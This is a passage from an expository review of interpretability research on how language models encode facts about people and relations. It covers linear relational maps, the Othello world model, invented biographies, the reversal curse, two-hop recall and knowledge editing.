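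Lu and colleagues also looked at wrong answers about real people and things. For highly linear relations, these were usually real things of the right kind, such as naming Nike as the maker of a camera part. For less linear ones, the models more often invented a name. One model said that the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father was Salomon Menuhin, but Lu and colleagues found no publicly known person of that name. A model could produce that plausible surname without any information about his father. The study is correlational, and some relations may be easier to guess.

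### Relations stated in the prompt

A prompt can also describe people the model has no stored facts about. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that followed from them. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could generally work out that Alice was Carol's grandmother. They could still do this when the names were random three-letter strings, so they weren't relying on anything they had learned about the names.

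A model might store such a relation the way it seems to store learned facts, by adding an attribute like "has mother Alice" to the activation at "Beth". Or it might represent the structure of the family separately and assign each name a role in it. To find out which, the researchers recorded the activations for a second text, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona", and replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve" in every layer.

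The model now answered as if Eve's mother were Alice. If the activations at "Eve" had carried the attribute "has mother Daisy", it should have answered Daisy. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the second "Beth" was still in place, so Eve had taken over Beth's role in the whole family. The same pattern appeared in every model that could do the task, and for other relations such as who was older than whom.

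Qin and colleagues propose that the activation at a name is roughly a sum of two parts:

$$a(n, k) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(k)$$

Here $n$ is the name and $k$ is its role in the family. If this is right, the difference between two roles should be the same vector for every name. The researchers computed that difference from one pair of texts and applied it to people in another. The model then answered as if those people had exchanged roles. They also found that the models mostly stored each stated relation as a separate link and combined the links only when a question required it.

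This is closer to a world model than anything in the experiments on mothers and fathers, because the structure stays the same when the people in it change. However, the model has only just encountered these families. Qin and colleagues took the idea of attributes attached to names from earlier work on learned facts but did not test such facts, so the contrast depends on comparing separate experiments that used different methods.

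A prompt can also contradict a relation the model has learned. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. They then applied each relation's map to the activation at the last mention of the subject, such as the map for capitals at the last "England". The true answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time, so the activation at the name often still encoded the learned fact when the model repeated the false one. The same might happen if a prompt gave Mary Shelley a different mother, but this method would not test that well because the map for mothers rarely extracts the right answer for anyone.

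## Networks trained on invented people, family trees and games

Qin and colleagues invented the families in their prompts so that no model could rely on stored facts about them. Other researchers apply the same idea to the training data. Nobody can check all the text that Llama-2 or GPT-J was trained on. If one of them answers that the mother of *Frankenstein*'s author wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, it may have combined two facts, or it may be repeating a sentence from an encyclopedia. Researchers who train a network from scratch on their own data know every fact it was given. If its activations then track a property that the data never mentions, the network must have inferred it from those facts. However, these networks are small and their training data covers simple subjects.

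### Two family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, so each English person had an Italian counterpart. Hinton used 12 relations, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew. This gave 104 questions, each pairing a person with a relation and having one or two correct answers. Colin, for example, has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret.

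The network took a person and a relation as input rather than text, and it was not a language model. Each person had one input unit, so the input made Colin no more similar to his sister Charlotte than to an Italian grandfather. The person's unit fed into six units, whose activities form a vector of six numbers for that person. The relation fed into a separate six units. Two further layers combined the results, and 24 output units, one for each person, gave the answer. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the questions, going through them 1,500 times.

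The input contained only names and relations, but some of the six units for people came to encode facts about the families:

- Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an Englishman and his Italian counterpart had similar vectors.
- Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle one.
- Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

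These properties help to answer the questions. For example, a unit in a later layer might respond when the person is from the oldest generation and the relation is "husband", and make answers from that generation more likely, whichever family the question is about. Hinton called such a step a micro-inference, and several together can narrow 24 people down to one.

None of the six units encoded whether a person was male or female. Hinton's explanation is that every relation in the list already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt, for example, is always a woman. The vectors therefore seem to contain what the questions required rather than a general description of each person. There is also some evidence that the network used this information, because everything the later layers received about the person passed through those six units, and training kept shrinking the connections,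 leaving large ones only where they reduced errors.

Hinton trained the network twice, from different random starting points, and tested it on the four questions left out of training. It got all four right once and three right the other time. Guessing at random among the 24 people would rarely do as well. Relying on direct associations between people would do worse than guessing, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer in training but had appeared with other people. Still, four questions are very few, and the other 100 answers greatly limit what the missing ones could be. In each tree, five marriages, the parents of six people and everyone's sex are enough to work out all 52 answers.

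### A board reconstructed from moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, took a similar approach with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move turns over the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The researchers generated 20 million games of random legal moves, wrote each one as a list of squares, and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next square, without telling it anything about the board or the rules.

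After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. This second network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on test games that were not in its training data.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A list of moves does not state this directly, because a disc can change colour many times during a game. On the trained network, a nonlinear probe was wrong for only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes were wrong for at least 20%. On an untrained network, both kinds of probe were wrong for at least 25%.

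In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the earlier linear probes had tested for the wrong property. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A black disc therefore changes from "mine" to "yours" with every turn, and no single direction in the activations represents "black". When they fitted linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Likewise, if a linear probe or map fails to find someone's mother, the network may still encode her in terms that researchers have not thought of.

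Both teams also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. They changed the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour. If the network uses the representation, it should then predict moves that are legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues made the change by adding a single vector at each layer. They counted how many moves legal on the altered board were missing from the network's top predictions and how many illegal ones appeared there. The network averaged 2.7 such errors without the change and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more complicated method reduced the average to 0.12. Their method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, which the network could not have encountered in training.

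The board therefore counts as a representation, and it is one of the clearest examples of a world model in a transformer. But it doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represents the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use simpler rules late in the game, when most squares are full and the empty ones are more likely to be legal moves. Altering the represented board still had the expected effect late in the game.

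The result seems to hold for more than one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with similar internal features and up to 99% accuracy.

The comparison between people and an Othello board is limited, because a network can calculate the colour of every square from the moves and the rules, but it has to memorise that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. No rule leads to that fact from her name or her father's. Family relations are somewhere in between, since a rule makes a parent's sister an aunt, but no rule determines who someone's mother is. Training also puts more pressure on the Othello network to be accurate. A mistake about one square can soon lead it to predict an illegal move, whereas a mistake about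 Mary Shelley's mother raises the loss only in the few passages that mention her mother.

An Othello position is also more like a family described in a prompt than one that a model learned about in training. The position differs from game to game, and the network infers it from the moves in its input.

### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers that began in 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li studied arbitrary facts that a network has to store. They wrote biographies for 100,000 invented people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They trained transformers on everyone's biography and on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the transformers with questions about the other half.

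When each invented person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text but answered very few of the questions. When each person had several biographies, with the facts worded and ordered differently, the models answered almost all of the questions. A model can therefore memorise a fact in a form that it cannot use to answer a question.

Probes suggested why. In the models trained on varied biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li could read a person's attributes from the activation at the end of the name. In the other models, they usually couldn't recover an attribute until just before the text stated it. Suppose the only text about Mary Shelley reads "Mary Shelley was born in London. Her father was William Godwin. She wrote *Frankenstein*." A model can learn to predict the title from everything before it, including "London" and "Godwin". That is little help with the question "What did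 Mary Shelley write?", which supplies only the name. If other texts mention the novel first, or leave out London, the name is the only reliable clue, so training favours making the title retrievable from the name alone.

This helps to explain when a person's attributes are encoded at their name, as in the three-stage account of recall. It may also partly explain why linear relational maps work better for facts that occur often in training text, since those facts probably also appear in more varied wording. When the researchers added a second group of people with many biographies each, the models became much better at answering questions about people with only one. The models seem to have learned a general way of storing facts from the well-covered people and applied it to the rest.

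Many people in these biographies shared the same attribute values, which came from lists such as a few hundred cities. But a mother's name usually applies to only one person or a few siblings. Varied wording might make such a fact easier to retrieve from the person's name, but these experiments do not show that one linear map would then work for everybody's mother.

Ravfogel and colleagues cite two later papers in the series. One found that simple operations on stored facts require more capacity than retrieving the facts. The other estimated that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

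### Links that training never states

A network that has to memorise arbitrary links could keep them in something like a table. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, argue that networks often do something else. They compare two ways of computing a score for how likely item $v$ is to follow item $u$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the vector for $u$:

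$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels and the matrix $W$ lists the links between them. Geometric memory has no separate list, so the vectors must be arranged to give linked items a high score. This arrangement can also place items close together that never occurred together in training.

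A small example shows how. Suppose that a network learns two chains of links and nothing else:

- *Frankenstein* – Mary Shelley – Mary Wollstonecraft – *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*
- *The Republic* – Plato – Aristotle – *Poetics*

Only neighbours in a chain occur together in the training data, so an associative memory gives *Frankenstein* a score of 0 with both *A Vindication* and *The Republic*. Suppose instead that each item has a vector of two numbers, chosen to capture the strongest pattern in the links. In the first chain the books get (0.47, 0) and the women (0.77, 0), and in the second the books get (0, 0.47) and the men (0, 0.77). *Frankenstein* now has a score of 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.22 with *A Vindication* but still 0 with *The Republic*. The vectors reflect the indirect link between *Frankenstein* and *A Vindication*, although the two never occur together in the training data.

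The example also shows a drawback. *Frankenstein* has a score of 0.36 with both Mary Shelley and Mary Wollstonecraft, so the network could not identify which of them wrote it. Adding a third number for each person and book fixes this. If that number is 0.47 for *Frankenstein*, 0.29 for Shelley, −0.29 for Wollstonecraft and −0.47 for *A Vindication*, the book's score with Shelley rises to 0.50 and its score with Wollstonecraft falls to 0.22. But the score between the two books falls back to 0. A probe could still recover their connection from the first number, although the total no longer shows it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise describe retrieval from geometric memory as approximate, and note that it may lead a model to invent associations.

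Their main experiment used a star-shaped graph, with many separate paths of equal length leading out from a central point. They trained a transformer on every individual link, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, they also trained it to give the first step from the centre when shown the point at the far end. They then tested it on the remaining paths, which it had seen only as separate links. On graphs with up to 50,000 points, and on paths up to ten links long, its accuracy was far above chance and in some cases perfect.

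If the network used associative memory, it would have to follow the links back one at a time, and training did not show it the intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that this would be extremely hard to learn. Their support is partly informal, but networks failed at the task when the researchers kept their vectors fixed at random values. In the successful networks, the vector for the end of a path was closer to the vector for the first point on that path than to the vectors for the first points on other paths. This pattern also appeared when they trained a network only on individual links, without questions about paths.

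It is not clear why networks arrange their vectors like this. They were large enough to store the links associatively, and for graphs of this kind a geometric memory takes up about as much space as an associative one. It is also no easier to find. On very small graphs, training could produce an associative memory in two steps but took about 100 to produce the geometric arrangement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced part of the effect in a simpler network with no middle layers, which kept mainly the strongest patterns in the links even when it had room for all of them. Compressing word counts has a similar effect.

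If this happens in language models, word associations and a world model are less distinct than they first appear, because memorising pairs can itself produce information about how distant items are connected. But the links in these experiments don't specify the type of relation. Closeness between Mary Shelley and Mary Wollstonecraft would not show that one was the other's mother. Co-occurrence counts have the same limit. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also caution that it is far from obvious whether their findings apply to natural language, where names are split into tokens and relations are stated less regularly.

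### A person's vector as a sum of answers

Ravfogel and colleagues' theory includes types of relation. In it, a person's vector is a sum of answers, and a feed-forward step selects one of them. Their proof constructs such a network, and a small version for Mary Shelley is easy to work through by hand.

Every possible answer has a code made of the numbers 1 and −1. Suppose that the codes are $(1,-1)$ for Mary Wollstonecraft, $(-1,1)$ for Percy Shelley and $(1,1)$ for *Frankenstein*. The relations are numbered 1 for mother, 2 for husband and 3 for novel. Mary Shelley's vector has a pair of places for each relation and one extra place at the end:

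$$s = (\underbrace{1,-1}_{\text{mother}},\ \underbrace{-1,1}_{\text{husband}},\ \underbrace{1,1}_{\text{novel}},\ 0)$$

This is still a sum, since each answer's term is zero outside its own pair of places. The token for a relation has zeros everywhere except in the last place, which contains the relation's number. For the question about her husband, attention adds the two vectors, and the result is $(1,-1,-1,1,1,1,2)$. The feed-forward step then computes a threshold for each relation $\ell$, where $j$ is the relation in the question:

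$$t_\ell = 2\,|\ell - j|$$

The threshold is 0 for the relation in the question and at least 2 for the others. The step applies the following function to each number $v$ in the pair for relation $\ell$:

$$g(v) = \max(v - t_\ell,\, 0) - \max(-v - t_\ell,\, 0)$$

If the threshold is 0, this returns $v$ unchanged. If it is 2 or more, both terms are 0, because $v$ is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1. For the question about her husband, the step gives:

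| Part of the vector | Numbers | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | (1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| Husband | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 1) |
| Novel | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0) |

Adding the outputs gives $(-1,1)$, the code for Percy Shelley. If the last place contained 1 instead of 2, the same step would return Mary Shelley's mother, and 3 would return *Frankenstein*. The feed-forward step contains no facts about Mary Shelley, so it would also work for Plato if his vector contained the answers about him.

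The main result is that the necessary vector length is roughly proportional to $R \log N$, the number of relations multiplied by the logarithm of the number of people. The growth is logarithmic in the number of people because each extra place in a code doubles the number of possible codes. The construction uses $6R\log_2 N + 1$ numbers per vector, where the factor of 6 leaves room for codes that are not too similar. With three relations and 4,096 people, that is 217 numbers, and doubling the number of people adds only 18. The construction moves the facts from the feed-forward step into the vectors. Each person needs a vector, so the total amount of storage still grows with the number of people.

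Ravfogel and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training leads to the same arrangement. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 items, with up to 16 relations. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough for the transformers to learn every fact, although the construction would need 1,153 for 16 relations. When they kept the vectors fixed at random values, the transformers needed up to 512 numbers and relied more on their other parameters. In a separate test with eight relations, the vector length needed grew with the logarithm of the number of items when the network could learn its vectors, and much faster when it could not.

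They also edited a vector to change its answer for one relation. In networks with enough capacity, the output changed for that relation and mostly stayed the same for the others. This shows that the network uses the terms in the vector, so they are representations of the answers.

With vectors of only 48 numbers, a network answered 59% of the questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave the correct answer to a different question about the same item, like naming Mary Shelley's mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, when asked for her husband. Random wrong answers would be of this kind 0.4% of the time. In a network with fixed random vectors and similar accuracy, 39% of errors were of this kind. In these errors, the network had found the right item, but the overlapping terms seem to have become hard to separate. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that some false statements by large language models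 could have a similar cause, but they have not tested this.

A question about the mother of *Frankenstein*'s author is harder because it needs two steps. The novel's vector contains a code for Mary Shelley, but may not contain her whole vector, which includes a code for her mother. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a network answering directly needs either much longer vectors, which include the answers to such combined questions, or many more parameters elsewhere. If the network can first write "Mary Shelley", it can look up her vector and needs only one more simple step. In experiments with 2,048 items, small trained networks answered chains of four relations almost perfectly when they wrote out each intermediate answer, and did much worse when they answered directly.

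### Sums of attributes in pretrained models

The toy networks had one token for each person, so a single looked-up vector could hold all of that person's attributes. In a large language model, the looked-up vector for "Shelley" is the same for Mary, Percy and everyone else with that name. If such a model contains a similar sum, its layers have to assemble it as they process the name.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for signs of this in five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They collected facts about 866 people, as well as companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to use the activation at a name to predict the vector the model uses to produce the first token of the answer. They then tested the probe on people left out of its training set.

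Each prediction's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct token, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. For people, the average score rose from 0.44 for the looked-up vectors, before any layer had processed the name, to 0.69 at the best layer. The 0.44 is not surprising for attributes that names often reveal, such as gender and language. The increase across the layers fits the idea that the model adds a person's attributes to the activation.

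They repeated the test with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that three of the models could already state. The probes ranked the correct token first for 53% to 55% of these facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. They did so for between 30% and 40% of the facts about a person's place of birth.

These results agree with the theory but do not confirm it. Researchers can read several attributes from the same activation, but this would also be true if the model stored them in some other way. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they have only correlations for the large pretrained models. In the small networks, but not the large ones, they edited one answer and checked that the others stayed the same.

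The results also depend on which relations were tested. For people, the probes covered gender, religion, occupation, main language, and the century, city and country of birth. Many people share the same answer to each of these. The researchers had asked for the names of parents and spouses when they compiled the data, but the final set doesn't include them. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether models represent who Mary Shelley's mother or husband was. The linear relational maps did very badly on parents.

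Authorship is missing too, although the data on films include directors and screenwriters. Films had the lowest scores of the five categories in every model, between 0.38 and 0.51 at the best layer. Each score is an average that includes easier relations such as genre and original language, so it does not show how well the probes could identify a film's screenwriters.

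## Whether the stored facts fit together

A probe that reads one attribute at a time cannot show whether a model's facts are connected. Someone who knows that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* can use that fact to answer questions about either the novelist or the novel, and can combine it with what they know about Shelley's mother. If they learned that somebody else wrote the novel, they would change all the answers that depend on it. Researchers have tested language models on each of these abilities.

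### Running a relation backwards

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough to count as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son.

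The two questions differ in difficulty because people write far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, though the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry. The researchers could not check which sentences about these families GPT-4 was trained on.

They therefore gave GPT-3 and Llama-1 further training on invented people, with sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and 30 rewordings of each fact. Some facts always put the name first and others always put the description first. The largest GPT-3 model gave these results:

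| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After a description, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the dataset. Using larger models did not help, and neither did adding other people to the training data whose facts appeared in both orders. But models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the difficulty is in what training stores, not in recognising that the statement and its reverse are equivalent.

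*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces this to the direction of training. Because a model predicts each token only from earlier ones, the sentence "Mary Shelley's mother was Mary Wollstonecraft" raises

$$P(\text{Mary Wollstonecraft} \mid \text{Mary Shelley's mother was})$$

but does nothing directly for the probability of "Mary Shelley" after a question about Wollstonecraft's daughters. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about the mother to the model's representation of the daughter. Nothing in the loss requires a matching change to its representation of the mother.

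Later models do better on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a question direct if its answer came second in the source text, and reverse if its answer came first. They compared the two on facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage up to the answer. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap from about nine points to two. Twelve of the 13 models did at least slightly better on direct questions.

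In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. The result doesn't quite show this, because a model given "Mary Shelley" as an option can use the forward link from her to *Frankenstein*, without any link from the novel to her. The smaller gap on real facts is also ambiguous, because other texts may state the same facts in the opposite order.

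### What the remedies change

Most remedies supply the missing direction during training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also trained models on a copy of each text with the words in reverse order but the names intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training models to fill in hidden parts of sentences. On invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45% for Google's Gemma-3 4B and 86% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. When training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell to zero.

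Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that the successful models stored one fact usable in both directions. They compared a model's activations when it answers a forward question with those when it answers the reverse, and found them far apart, with no consistent linear step from one to the other. They take this as evidence of two separate entries. The distance is weak evidence by itself, since the model is about to produce a different name in each case. But together with the need to train on the missing name, it suggests that the remedies add a second fact instead of making the first usable in both directions.

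In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested another remedy by adding seemingly uninformative statements like "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts like "Alice's husband is Bob". A model with 1 billion parameters then answered up to half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none without the additions.

A simplified version of their proof, with one couple, shows how this could work. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the person in the question and the rows for the person in the answer, with Mary Shelley first and Percy second. Learning that Mary's husband is Percy puts a 1 in the bottom left. The entry $x$ leads from Percy to Mary, which is the link that the reversed question needs. Without and with the extra statements, the matrix is

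$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & x\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the one-layer network that Ma and colleagues analysed, training favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that rewards simple patterns. For a matrix with two rows and two columns, its square is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant:

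$$\lVert W_1 \rVert_*^2 = 1 + x^2 + 2|x|, \qquad \lVert W_2 \rVert_*^2 = 3 + x^2 + 2|1 - x|$$

The first is smallest when $x = 0$, so the network learns nothing about Percy's wife. The second is smallest when $x = 1$, so the reversed link appears even though no training sentence states it.

The proof assumes that a person has the same vector in a question as in an answer, which may not be true in large models. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes that the curse arises partly because a model represents a concept differently when it reads the name than when it has to predict it. Network designs that enforced consistency could overcome the curse, but only if the researchers specified where each concept was. A model may therefore have two representations of one person. Sakata and colleagues' clustering experiments compared only names that a model had read, so they could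 not detect this difference.

Models can get around this problem by reasoning in writing. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash about invented celebrities and then rewarded it for reasoning that led to correct answers. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed names one at a time, recalled what each person was known for, and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist before finding the diver. Each recall went from name to description, the direction in which the model had learned the facts.

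This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts per question, but much less well than putting the whole dataset in the prompt. The model sometimes recalled a description incorrectly, and it could succeed only if it proposed the right name. The dataset had only 120 names, so finding the author of an obscure novel this way would be much harder.

### The unnamed person in the middle

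The prompt "The mother of the author of *Frankenstein* was" does not name Mary Shelley. A model could complete it by first identifying Shelley and then retrieving her mother's name, or by using a direct association between the novel and Mary Wollstonecraft.

Researchers have therefore looked for the middle entity in the activations. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token it makes most likely. In a model trained on two-step questions, the unnamed middle entity had a high probability by layer 5, at the token for the first relation. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar sequence in Gemma-2-27B, using prompts that pair a city with the capital of its country, such as Lausanne and Bern. The model seems to infer the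 country before the capital, mainly through a few attention heads.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that a model uses the middle entity. The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy also studied how it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found active features for Texas, which the sentence does not name. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The Texas features therefore count as a representation of the state in this case. But the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Ravfogel and colleagues cite other studies that found the same mixture of chaining and direct association.

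To estimate how often models chain facts, researchers have to exclude such shortcuts. They can remove questions whose starting point and answer often occur together in text, or that a model can guess from only part of the question. A stricter method is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes further training of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The failure therefore doesn't show that models never chain facts. Perhaps they store a fact learned in brief further training in a less usable form than one they have seen in many contexts.

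Ryan Greenblatt (2026) used real facts instead, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*. He asked questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?", choosing combinations that were unlikely to appear in training text. Models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro about 60%. A model that could recall both facts and always combine them would do better.

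Smaller models can struggle even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later paper in the series with the invented biographies, trained and tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said which of them each of three other people shared a birth year with. The model then had to give the birth year of one of those other people. The largest transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The larger models in Qin and colleagues' experiments could combine family relations in a prompt, so size may account for much of the difference.

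The order of the layers may explain why two easy steps are hard to combine. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The models usually identified the performer in earlier layers and the spouse in later ones. If a model identifies the performer too late, the remaining layers may not contain the information about the spouse. To test this, the researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is generous because it counts a question as solved if any of many choices worked. Still, it suggests that the models often had both facts but too few remaining layers to combine them.

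A model that can write "Mary Shelley" before answering avoids this problem, as the theory of multi-step recall predicts. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments, Gemini with written reasoning combined two separately learned facts roughly as well as it did when all the training documents were in its prompt. Written reasoning helped much less with pure reversals, which have no middle step to write down.

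### Carrying a correction through

Researchers can change a fact inside a model by editing its parameters. Suppose an edit makes Jane Austen the mother of Mary Shelley. The model should then name Austen as the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*, and Austen's mother as Shelley's grandmother. It should still name William Godwin as Shelley's father. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects. They tested several editing methods on about 5,000 edits and found that none changed the related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead worked better.

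*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can combine an edited fact with other facts. After one editing method had changed facts in GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 97% of direct questions about them, but it gave the right new answer to only 8% of questions that combined an edited fact with others. Before the edits, it had answered 43% of these combined questions correctly.

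The editing method may explain this result even if the model's facts were connected. The edit changes feed-forward steps in particular layers, so a model that arrives at Mary Shelley only after those layers can't use the edited fact about her mother. Kevin Meng and colleagues also found that edits did not carry over to the reversed question, as expected if the model stores each direction of a fact separately.

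Later work supports the view that the method matters. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared parameter edits with training on many generated documents that treat a false claim as true. Parameter edits produced shallow changes, while training on documents often led the model to apply the claim to questions several steps removed from it and to maintain it when challenged. This training was less reliable for claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. However, varied documents may state some of a claim's consequences, so a model trained on them has fewer of them to infer.

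### Good routes from an incoherent map

Tests of consequences are useful because a model can answer correctly even when it lacks the underlying structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, for example, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a new pair of start and destination points, the models nearly always produced legal turns and usually reached the destination, so by that standard they had learned the street map.

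The researchers then checked whether the models treated equivalent positions alike. Two routes to the same junction leave a driver with the same options, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. It should also distinguish routes that end at different junctions. Models trained on efficient journeys often failed both tests. The researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted a model's directions, and it contained streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others. Forcing detours at about 1% of turns reduced the share of successful journeys from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

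A transformer trained on random routes was much more coherent, and so was an Othello network trained on random games. Efficient journeys keep to a limited set of routes, so a model can learn to continue them without representing how all the streets connect.

Most questions about famous authors are like those efficient journeys, because many writers have already answered them. A test like Vafa and colleagues' would compare what a model says after "Mary Shelley", "the author of *Frankenstein*" and "Percy Shelley's second wife". All three refer to the same woman, so the same statements about her should be acceptable after each. The test examines only a model's output, so even if the model failed, some of its layers might represent her more consistently than its answers do.

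### Whether people do any better

One reply is that human knowledge is not very tidy either. Berglund and colleagues point out that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and that psychologists have repeatedly found backward recall harder than forward recall. Calderon and colleagues compare their results to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, when a person can't recall it but would recognise it, and may find it by thinking about related things.

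People's beliefs can also conflict. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His mental map of the town was as impossible as the map Vafa and colleagues reconstructed, but he clearly had beliefs about Nassau Street. So representing something doesn't require perfect consistency.

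The reply is less convincing for the invented celebrities. A model recalled the description from the name half the time, but did no better than chance at recalling the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect this stark in humans. Someone who had learned that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film might struggle to recall her name when asked who directed it, but would usually find it more familiar than a random name.

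Part of this difference may come from comparing different stages of learning. A person who reads a sentence about Barrington can notice at the time that it also answers who directed the film, and remember that too. Ordinary training has no such step. The closest equivalent to that reader is a model with the sentence in its prompt, and models reverse such sentences easily. This comparison helps explain how a model can reason well about a family it has just read about and still fail to connect what it learned about another family in training.

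## What a model encodes about the writer of a text

Nearly all the experiments so far concern people mentioned in a text. A model might also encode something about the person who wrote the text, for example about Mary Shelley when it processes an unsigned page of her prose.

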